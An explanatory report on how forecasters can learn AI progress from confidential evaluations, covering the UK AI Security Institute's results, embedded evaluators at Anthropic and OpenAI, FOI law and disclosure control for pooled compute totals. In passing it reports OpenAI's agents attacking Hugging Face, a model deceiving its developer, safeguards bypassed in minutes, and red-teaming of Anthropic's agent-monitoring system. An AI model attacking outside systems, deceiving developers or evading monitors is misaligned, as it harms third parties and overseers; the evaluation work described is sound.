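The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had mostly shared its results with AI companies and other parts of government. In December 2025 it published a summary, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as a way to strengthen transparency and public understanding.

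The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from different companies and does not label the tested models. Most of its charts show the best score that any model had reached by each date.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
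| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The first row is the easiest for forecasters to use. The institute estimates that the length of these tasks doubled at least every eight months or so. A rough check supports this. Growth from 10 to 60 minutes in about 29 months would mean a doubling every 11 months, and actual growth was faster because the first figure was under 10 minutes and the last was over an hour. The percentages are harder to project because they can't exceed 100%.

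Without the models' names, forecasters can't match the scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates to see whether larger training runs explain the gains. They also can't repeat the tests on the same models, and the institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret to prevent misuse.

Results can mislead when the companies behind them aren't named. In the report, the AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute doesn't identify the companies, and it found that the safeguards of even very recent models differed widely. The 40-fold difference may only show that one company worked harder on safeguards than another. A forecaster who took it for a six-month rate of progress would expect safeguards to become 1,600 times harder to break in a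 year.

The charts also place each model at its original release date, although the institute sometimes tested a later version. For some models from before 2025, this may overstate early scores and understate the rate of growth. Forecasters could correct any error if they knew which versions the institute had tested. The release dates also weaken the anonymity, because readers can often guess which model came out on a particular day.

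### A faster doubling time in 2026

The AI Security Institute's 2026 reports on hacking do name the models. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The institute's earlier estimate was eight months. Task length grows 5.9-fold in a year at the new rate, compared with 2.8-fold at the old one. The institute had reached the new estimate internally in February, so for about three months it knew of a much faster growth rate than the one it had given the public.

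The two estimates are not strictly comparable. The older one appears to come from a series that began in early 2023, while the newer one uses a series that begins with the first reasoning models. If growth sped up in late 2024, a series that started then would give a shorter doubling time even without new data. The newer estimate also uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, but this matters less, because the institute's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both levels.

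Forecasters can judge the new figure better than the old one because the AI Security Institute explains how uncertain it is. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks give 4.2 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test couldn't measure the longest task it could complete.

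Those results are from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps scores comparable between models. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a task length.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Its staff had tested models for three years, often before release, and still underestimated the next few months of progress.

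Forecasters can't calculate a growth rate when results jump from no successes to complete success, but the cost of the attack may be more useful. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the institute kept reporting this cost for new models, forecasters could follow progress even after every model passed the test, though they would have to adjust for changes in OpenAI's prices.

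Mathur also quotes the institute's admission that a setup error gave the models more network access than intended, a detail that a pooled chart might have left out. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute still considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

### Asking for the scores under UK law

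A public authority normally has 20 working days to answer a request under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. A forecaster could ask the institute for the release date and test scores of every model in its December 2025 charts, without the models' names.

Section 41 of the Act protects information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which someone could successfully sue. It would probably cover a training-compute figure that OpenAI gave the institute in confidence. The section applies less clearly to test scores, because the institute's own staff produced them. The institute could argue that a score for an unreleased model still reveals something confidential about the model.

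The institute would more likely rely on Section 43 to withhold scores. That section covers trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests. Even then, the institute could refuse only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in release. The forecaster could argue that releasing a two-year-old score would do a company little harm and would help the public judge how fast AI is advancing. The US exemption for commercial information has no such public-interest test.

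The national security exemptions could still defeat the request. Under Section 24, the institute would again have to weigh the public interest, but Section 23 gives absolute protection to information that comes from or relates to certain security bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute built its harder hacking simulations in consultation with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, so a forecaster would have a better chance of getting software or chemistry scores. Another exemption covers unfinished research that an authority plans to publish. The institute could cite it for recent scores, since it intends to produce regular editions of the trends report.

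UK law gives requesters more access to simple summaries. In *Johnson* (2007), a tribunal treated an authority as holding an answer if it had the "building blocks" and could assemble them without much skill or judgment. The institute might therefore have to look up the best score in each quarter, but not fit a new growth curve. If it refused, the forecaster could complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order release.

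### What METR has published from private access

METR has tested models under several kinds of private arrangement. In one, OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5 and some confidential background information for a report published in August 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, so the public had to trust that OpenAI hadn't removed anything important.

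METR has also reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Separately, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR investigated with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. These findings are detailed, but each describes one company or event, so forecasters can't calculate a trend from them.

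A 2026 METR report could be the first in a series. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which was the first assessment of internal risks to cover several companies. If METR ran the same test every year on the companies' best internal models and published the top score, forecasters could see how fast unreleased models were improving. METR would not have to say which company had the best model.

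### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish, and that both had sought considerable control because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

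Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

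Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned access tiers, where evaluators need approval before publishing their findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

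Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an OpenAI researcher mentioned that a new method had halved the cost of training, Apollo might know about an important change in the trend and be unable to report it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

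Most of this work is about safety, so forecasters may get little from it directly. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. METR may not learn the size of Anthropic's models, because Anthropic could treat the parameter count as part of the architecture.

Embedded evaluators could help forecasters more by checking figures that companies already publish. To check Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, METR could draw 200 pieces of work at random and judge whether Claude led each one. If it found the same share, the true figure would probably be between 20% and 32%. METR could publish that range without describing any of the research.

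A check like this would also partly answer the complaint that the teams are too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will miss problems in areas they don't have time to examine. He is probably right about unknown risks, but it takes far fewer people to verify one number using a random sample, provided the company gives them a complete list of the work to sample from.

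### Regular reports on internal models

Developers could also report on their internal models themselves, as Charnock and colleagues propose. The reports would cover models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining the systems used for training, even if customers could also use those models. Otherwise, a company could stop reporting on its main research model by selling access to it.

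Besides capabilities, companies would describe the models' uses, safety measures and internal rules. Charnock and colleagues would let companies decide for now what to publish and what to report confidentially, but they suggest how to handle several items that matter to forecasters.

| Item | Public version | Confidential version | Use in forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests relevant to AI research | The scores | None suggested | Measuring progress before release |
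| Share of internal computing that these models use | A normalized or general figure | Exact figures | Tracking the growth of automated research |
| Relationship to released models | The model family, after a short delay | The model family, immediately | Estimating how far internal models are ahead |
| Tasks and independence | A general description of the tasks | Specific uses and how independently the models work | Seeing which research jobs AI has taken over |

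Companies that found the full list too burdensome could start by reporting four items: the worrying behavior they monitor, their safety measures, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, and the share of changes to their training systems that a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number, which forecasters could follow over time. But a fall from 90% to 60% might mean either that AI had become more reliable or that the company had become less careful.

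The shorter list leaves out test scores and computing shares, which would help forecasters most. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking companies about the length of the tasks they give their internal models, but judged this less important for oversight. It might help forecasters even more, because they could compare it directly with METR's measurements of public models.

Outsiders would have trouble verifying any of these reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could be used against them later. This argument is more convincing for a precise claim, such as a test score, than for a vague one, such as that internal models are "somewhat more capable" than public ones.

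### Opening the research itself

The transparency plan in AI 2040, a scenario with accompanying policy proposals, would go much further. It would immediately make public nearly all research at the leading companies, including their algorithms, code and experiments. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit dangerous AI development and need to verify each other's compliance.

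Companies would train models only in monitored research data centers. A closed database would hold the model weights and some of the training data and settings, and no human could read it directly. Code, AI agents' written reasoning and most other records would go into a second database. Anyone could request information from it, and every answer would be public.

To make the weights harder to steal, operators would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief would need 23 days to copy a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, and would have to disguise the copy as ordinary outgoing data. The limit would barely affect forecasters, because a table with the date, compute and test scores of a thousand training runs would be smaller than a megabyte.

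Forecasters could also watch a model's error rate fall during training and pay to run experiments on unfinished versions. They would no longer have to estimate training compute from satellite images or wait for a company to release its best model.

A more restrictive option in the plan, "filtered transparency", would let American and Chinese auditors see what happened inside the data centers and write reports on current capabilities. Governments could publish redacted versions, so forecasters would again depend on a summary. The plan favors full publication mainly because it would improve decisions about safety. If only a few officials have the evidence, the main experts they can consult work for the companies they regulate. With full publication, outside experts could find mistakes that both the officials and the companies had missed.

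Full publication would also help secret projects copy new methods. The plan's very rough estimate is that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak, compared with 47% under filtered transparency. The plan's rationale for accepting this leakage is that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Companies would object strongly, since they would lose the kind of trade secrets that xAI is defending in court.

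Under the treaty, forecasters would find even complete data harder to extrapolate, because the pace of progress would depend on what the two governments allowed next. Without a treaty, forecasters would benefit most from the plan's public log of large training runs, which would list the date and compute of each. Companies could publish that log without releasing any code.

### Can forecasters trust a summary they can't check?

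Most existing arrangements depend on developers' goodwill. OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to give the UK institute its next model, and the White House has reportedly asked both to delay British access. Companies can also choose evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture will evaluate Anthropic through its AI business Faculty, Anthropic is funding the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

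A state could require access and assign the evaluators itself. Pollution control offers good evidence for assigning evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that normally chose and paid their own auditors. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less.

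AI evaluation would be harder to organize this way. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but only a few organizations can test the most capable models, and several of them already work with the companies. The study also combined the assignment of auditors with central payment and rechecks, so assigning evaluators might achieve much less without those other changes.

Under California's proposal for licensed evaluators, the state would receive their findings without redactions, so companies could no longer use redactions to hide evidence from officials. But the public could learn less than it does from METR's arrangement with Anthropic unless the law also required a public version. If it did, an official could read both versions and confirm that the redactions didn't change a published growth rate.

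Evaluators can also mislead forecasters by choosing which results to publish. The UK institute wrote about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 after both had beaten its trend. If it wrote only about models that beat the trend, readers would overestimate growth even though every report was accurate. Its report on Zero Energy avoided this by including GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The institute could also list every model it tests and the test date, even when it keeps the score secret. Forecasters would then know how many results were missing.

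Results for unnamed models are harder to defend because outsiders cannot repeat the test. Forecasters can sometimes compare them with another evaluator's results. The institute's figure of 4.7 months is close to METR's 4.2, although the two come from different tasks. The figures are not fully independent, since the institute borrowed METR's method and both evaluators tested many of the same models. The institute could allow a better check by naming the models in its charts a year later, when the scores would be less sensitive.

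Forecasters can also judge evaluators by their predictions. The institute was wrong about Zero Energy, and outsiders know this only because it published its prediction. If evaluators with confidential access regularly published dated predictions, forecasters could learn how much to trust them and whether they tended to expect progress too early or too late.

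## Publishing totals when only a few firms report

The UK's AI Security Institute left model names out of its trends report. A government office that collected training compute could go further and publish only the total of the companies' figures. Statistical agencies routinely do this with business surveys that cover hundreds of firms. But when only a handful of firms report, each can subtract its own figure from the total, and the remainder can reveal nearly as much as the individual figures.

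Suppose three developers tell an office how much compute they used last year. Firm A used 60 units (of, say, 10^25 FLOP each), firm B used 30 and firm C used 6, and the office publishes the total of 96. B can subtract its own 30 to learn that A and C used 66 between them, so A used at most 66, only 10% above the true figure. C learns much less, because subtracting its own 6 gives an upper limit of 90 for A, which is 50% above the true figure.

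### When is a total safe to publish?

Agencies usually test a total before publishing it and withhold it if it fails. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, describes the most common tests.

Under the minimum-count rule, a total is unsafe if it covers fewer than a set number of firms, usually three. If only two firms contributed, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. The total of 96 covers three firms, so it passes, even though B can estimate A's figure to within 10%. An agency might set a higher minimum if it thought firms would pool their figures, or that one adviser knew several firms' figures. A cloud company that rented chips to both B and C might also work out A's figure by subtracting theirs from the total.

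Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the largest one or more firms account for more than a set percentage of it. A has 62.5% of the total, so the total passes if the limit is 90% for a single firm. But a limit on one firm doesn't account for the second-largest firm subtracting its own figure from the total. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms have 50,000 and 49,000. By subtracting its own figure, the second-largest can estimate the largest firm's figure to within 2%. Both totals would fail a 90% limit on the two largest firms combined, since A and B have almost 94% of their total and the two firms in the sdcTools example have 99% of theirs.

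The p% rule tests directly how closely the second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's figure. If X is the total and x1 and x2 are the two largest figures, the total is unsafe when:

X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

Subtracting A's and B's figures from the total leaves 6, which is also how much B overestimates A's figure. If the agency chooses p = 15, this remainder must be at least 15% of 60, or 9, so the total fails. If it chooses p = 10, the minimum is 6 and the total just passes. sdcTools recommends this rule over a dominance rule for the two largest firms, because the dominance rule sometimes withholds totals that give nobody a close estimate.

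The agency also has to keep p secret. If it announced that p was 10 and then published the total, B would know that C had used at least a tenth as much as A. Since A and C used 66 units between them, B could work out that A used at most 60, which is exactly what A used.

### What rivals already know

Suppose A goes public and has to disclose its figure, as Anthropic did with its spending on compute. B can now subtract A's 60 and its own 30 from the total and learn that C used exactly 6. C can likewise learn that B used 30. The total still covers three firms, but it protects B and C no better than a total covering only those two firms.

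sdcTools describes an extreme version of this problem, in which 99 of the 100 firms in a total are on the stock market and publish the same figures. Anyone can add up the 99 and calculate the last one. Agencies can't plan for every such case, but an office that covered AI developers would have to take it seriously, because Anthropic and SpaceX are already listed and OpenAI may follow. Totals for spending would be more exposed than totals for training compute, which stock-market filings don't reveal.

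Rough estimates can also compromise confidentiality. If B already knows from chip purchases that C used between 3 and 9 units, B can use the total to work out that A used between 57 and 63. An extended version of the p% rule requires a larger remainder when rivals can estimate the smaller firms' figures well.

A company can agree to let an agency publish a total that might expose it. A would help by giving this consent, but not by publishing its own figure. If A consented and kept its figure private, the office would only have to protect B and C. A could subtract its 60 units from the total and conclude that B had used at most 36, which is 20% more than B actually used, so the total would pass with p = 15.

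Two totals that each look safe to publish can together reveal one firm's figure. Suppose California publishes a total of 90 for firms A and B, with their consent, and the EU publishes a total of 96 for A, B and C. Anyone can subtract to find that C's figure is 6. Within a single table, agencies prevent this by withholding a second figure along with the one they are protecting. Authorities in different places would have to coordinate before publishing.

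The office also has to treat companies with the same owner as one firm. If one company owned both B and C, it would know that they had used 36 units and could calculate A's figure exactly.

The office can make the total safe by including more firms. If it added smaller developers that had used 3 units in all, the total would be 99 and the remainder would be 9, just enough to pass with p = 15. A forecaster would lose very little, because the total would be only 3% higher. But this works only if the leading firm isn't too far ahead. If A used 200 units and B still used 30, the other firms would have to use at least 30 between them for the total to pass.

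### Delay, ranges, indices, noise and researcher access

If the total still fails, the office can publish something less revealing. Suppose that the year before, A used 14 units, B used 10 and C had not yet started, so the total grew from 24 to 96.

| Release | What readers see | B's upper limit for A's 60 | Cost to a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total now | 96 | 66 | None |
| One-year delay | 96, a year late | 66, a year late | No information about the latest year |
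| Range | 50 to 100 | 70 | Growth could be anywhere from 2x to 8x |
| Growth index | 4x | None, unless B can work out the earlier total | No information about the size of the total |
| Random noise of up to 10% | 100, for example | 81 | Measured growth could be anywhere from 3.3x to 4.9x |
| Access for vetted researchers | Results that officials have checked | Depends on the result | Other forecasters can't repeat the work |

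A delay protects firms because old figures lose commercial value, though rivals may be able to update them. If B assumes that A grew 4x like the total, it can multiply its old limit of 66 by four and get 264. If A did grow at that rate, it now uses 240, so B's estimate is 10% too high, as it was before. Delay protects firms better when their growth rates differ. It would also hide a recent slowdown from forecasters. If growth fell to 2x in the unpublished year, a forecaster who still assumed 4x would put the current total at 384 instead of 192.

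The office would need to choose the limits of each range carefully. For B's estimate of A to be at least 15% too high, the top of the range has to be 99 or more, so "50 to 100" is safe but "90 to 98" is not. The range in the table belongs to a series in which each range is twice as wide as the one before: 12.5 to 25, 25 to 50, and 50 to 100. A forecaster would learn little from these ranges about a single year's growth, but after four years at 4x a year, they could estimate annual growth to be between 3.4x and 4.8x. If the office published every quarter, readers would also learn roughly what the total was whenever it moved into a new range.

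A growth index gives trend researchers the exact growth rate, but a rival that can work out the total for any one year can use the index to calculate the totals for the others. Suppose A published its 14 units last year and then stopped publishing. B can add its own 10 to get 24, then multiply by four to get 96 again. Several AI developers used to publish their training compute, so the office should start the index in a year for which the largest companies haven't published figures.

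Forecasters also can't use an index to work out how soon growth will reach a limit, because an index shows only the growth rate. If developers can get enough chips and electricity for 400 units a year, a total of 96 can grow 4x only once more, but a forecaster needs the total to know that.

To add noise, the office multiplies the total by a secret random number, here between 0.9 and 1.1. If it publishes 100, B knows only that the true total is between 91 and 111. An unlucky draw would protect A less. If the office published 86.4, the lowest possible figure, B would again calculate an upper limit of 66 for A, although B wouldn't know how close that limit was to A's true figure.

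The office could multiply each year's total by the same secret number, which would give forecasters the exact growth rate while obscuring the totals themselves. But if one true total leaked, rivals could calculate the multiplier and recover all the others.

The office could also let approved researchers work with the individual figures in a secure facility, as the US Census Bureau does with companies' survey answers. The researchers could check whether Epoch AI's estimates for closed models are generally too high or too low, which would help forecasters who use them. Officials would still have to review the findings before release. If Epoch's public estimates for the three firms added up to 90, and a researcher reported that this was 6.25% too low, anyone could calculate the total of 96.

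### Can an anonymous incident count identify a company?

Tables of counts can also reveal a firm's identity, and sdcTools' *Frequency tables* calls the risky entries "unsafe cells". SB 53 requires California to anonymize its annual incident report but doesn't set a minimum count.

Suppose the report lists one case between July and September in which a model deceived its developer during internal use. If only one company has publicly described such a problem, readers will assume the case came from that company. They might be wrong, and the company might not be able to correct them without discussing its confidential reports.

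*Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* distinguishes external attackers, who use only the published table, from internal attackers, whose own data are in it. A developer could be an internal attacker. If the state reported two incidents and B had reported one of them, B would know that a competitor had reported the other. If C didn't yet have a model capable of causing that kind of incident, B would know that the competitor was A.

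A count of zero can reveal just as much. If the state's table showed no incidents of any kind for July to September 2026, readers would know that it left out the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

California could publish exact annual incident counts by type and leave out the quarter and whether the model was in internal use. Forecasters would lose some detail about timing, but they could still compare one year with the next. This would be better than showing every count below three as "fewer than three", because the first annual total may itself be that small, and forecasters then couldn't tell whether there had been no incidents or two.

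How much protection the companies need is also unclear, because SB 53's limits on what the report can include don't cover information that is merely embarrassing. Readers would learn little from an accurate count of incidents that companies have already announced.

### Private funds and lithium

The SEC, the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the European Commission already publish statistics from confidential business reports, but they differ in which data they make public.

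| Statistics | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's private-fund statistics | Quarterly totals and industry trends | Advisers' individual reports on Form PF |
| USGS mineral tables | Yearly production, trade and prices | Figures that would disclose a company's proprietary data |
| EU data-center database | National and EU totals for energy, water and power demand, with averages for efficiency | All reported figures for individual data centers |

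Private funds, such as hedge funds, raise money from institutions and wealthy people. According to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*, registered advisers must report to the agency on Form PF if they manage at least $150 million in these funds. SEC staff use the confidential reports to study markets and evaluate policy. The SEC released the first public summary in October 2015, with more than 50 tables and figures (Price, 2015, *SEC Releases Private Fund/Hedge Fund Industry Statistics and Trends in New Report*). In December 2020, it added detail on what certain hedge funds invest in and how much private funds borrow (SEC, 2020).

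The SEC can publish so much detail because the industry has thousands of funds. If 1,000 funds of equal size contributed to a total, a fund that subtracted its own figure would learn almost nothing about any other. Frontier AI has far too few companies for tables this detailed.

Regulators have proposed raising the reporting threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, which the Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, supports. Fewer advisers would report, so totals would fall even if the industry hadn't shrunk. The SEC could keep the series comparable by recalculating earlier totals using only advisers above the new threshold. The same problem could arise under an AI law if legislators raised its compute threshold as training runs grew. A higher threshold would also leave fewer companies in each total, making it harder to publish the totals without revealing a single company's data.

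The US lithium industry is a closer match for AI because it has few producers. All commercial-scale US production comes from one operation in Nevada. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* therefore prints "W", for "withheld", instead of a US production figure for every year from 2021 to 2025. It also leaves US output out of the world total, since readers could otherwise try to calculate it by subtracting the other countries' figures from that total.

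Even so, readers can work out a range for US production. In 2025 the United States imported about 3,800 metric tons of lithium and exported 2,000, for net imports of 1,800. USGS says that net imports were more than 50% of US consumption. If stocks didn't change, US producers supplied less than half of consumption, or under 1,800 tons. USGS lists some other minerals as "more than 75%", which suggests that the share for lithium was no higher than 75%. In that case US production was at least 600 tons.

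The USGS (2026) announced that US lithium production had increased in 2025, without saying by how much. Forecasters would learn very little from a similar announcement about AI, because nearly everyone expects training compute to grow and the dispute is over how fast.

USGS also doesn't release withheld figures later. Its 2026 edition still withholds lithium production for 2021, even though competitors would probably gain little from a five-year-old number. Outside analysts have to mark the gaps, as the think tank Third Way does for tungsten, antimony and several other minerals in *US Import Dependency and China’s Share*.

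The missing US figure hardly affects forecasts of the world's lithium supply. World production outside the United States was about 290,000 tons in 2025, so US output of less than 1,800 tons would be under 1% of the total. In AI, several of the largest companies don't publish their compute, so a total that left them out would be almost useless.

### The EU's dispute over data centers

The EU's data-center database is the closest of these precedents to AI, because some of the companies that develop frontier models also operate large data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on the power demand, energy and water use, and other details of every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment.

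The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU. It also publishes national averages by type and size of data center, but only for categories with at least three data centers. The rule counts data centers instead of companies, so one company could own all three. The regulation doesn't set a minimum for national totals. If only one data center in a country reported, the total would be that data center's energy use, and readers would know this because the Commission also publishes the number of data centers that report.

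Article 5(5) of the regulation makes all other information about individual data centers confidential. Authorities must treat the data as commercially sensitive when someone requests them under the EU's access-to-information laws. Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) traces this clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both had proposed the same article in early 2024, and the Commission added it almost word for word. Video Games Europe also asked for the change, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

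Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. Several cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case what needs protection. Members of the European Parliament later asked the Commission to drop the clause, Investigate Europe reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

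The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. Statisticians also worry that a company may refuse to answer a survey, or give a false answer, if it expects a rival to work out its figure. But only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. Confidentiality didn't persuade most operators to report, although publication might have discouraged even more.

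Such low participation also makes the totals an unreliable measure of growth, because reported energy use would rise as more operators complied, even if actual use stayed the same.

A forecaster of AI progress would learn little from the EU totals even if every firm reported, because the totals don't separate AI from other computing. Data centers in the EU used about 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 114 by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That is about 9% growth a year. Training compute could multiply many times over while total electricity use grew that slowly.

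In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme that would make some data on individual sites public. Every data center above 500 kilowatts would get a public label by August 15, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New Regulation On Rating Scheme And Consultation On Minimum Performance Standards* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine the proposal before it could take effect.

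The labels would grade each site's power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The grades run from A, for 1.15 or less, to G, for more than 1.9, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Grade B covers values from 1.15 to 1.25 in the European Commission's March draft of the *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026).

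Outside researchers could use these grades to improve their estimates of computing power. If building permits showed that a B-grade site drew 100 megawatts, its computing equipment would use 80 to 87 megawatts. The researchers would still need to know which chips the site contained and which company was using them.

### Applying the rules to AI proposals

Charnock and colleagues' proposal for reports on internal models already includes delays and normalized figures, but each company would publish its own report. Readers would see that A had grown 4.3x and B had grown 3x, and if one of A's actual figures leaked, they could calculate the rest of its series. An office that collected the reports and published only the combined growth of 4x would hide the differences between companies. Publishing an average would protect the companies no better than publishing a total, because anyone who knows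 the number of companies can multiply the average by it to get the total.

The combined forecast that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have discussed could also expose a single company's figure. The median of an odd number of forecasts is always one of them, so a median of five would be one company's exact forecast. This is less of a problem if nobody can tell which company made that forecast. But with only three companies, those with the earliest and latest forecasts would each know that the median came from one of two rivals.

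Forecasters often care most about the leading model, and pooling can't protect the leader's figure. Each top score in the AI Security Institute's charts is one company's exact result with the name removed. The largest training run of the year would likewise be A's own figure of 60 units. If an office published only how much the largest run had grown, 4.3x in this example, any rival that knew A was ahead in both years would learn A's growth rate and could calculate its current compute from the 14 units A published the year before.
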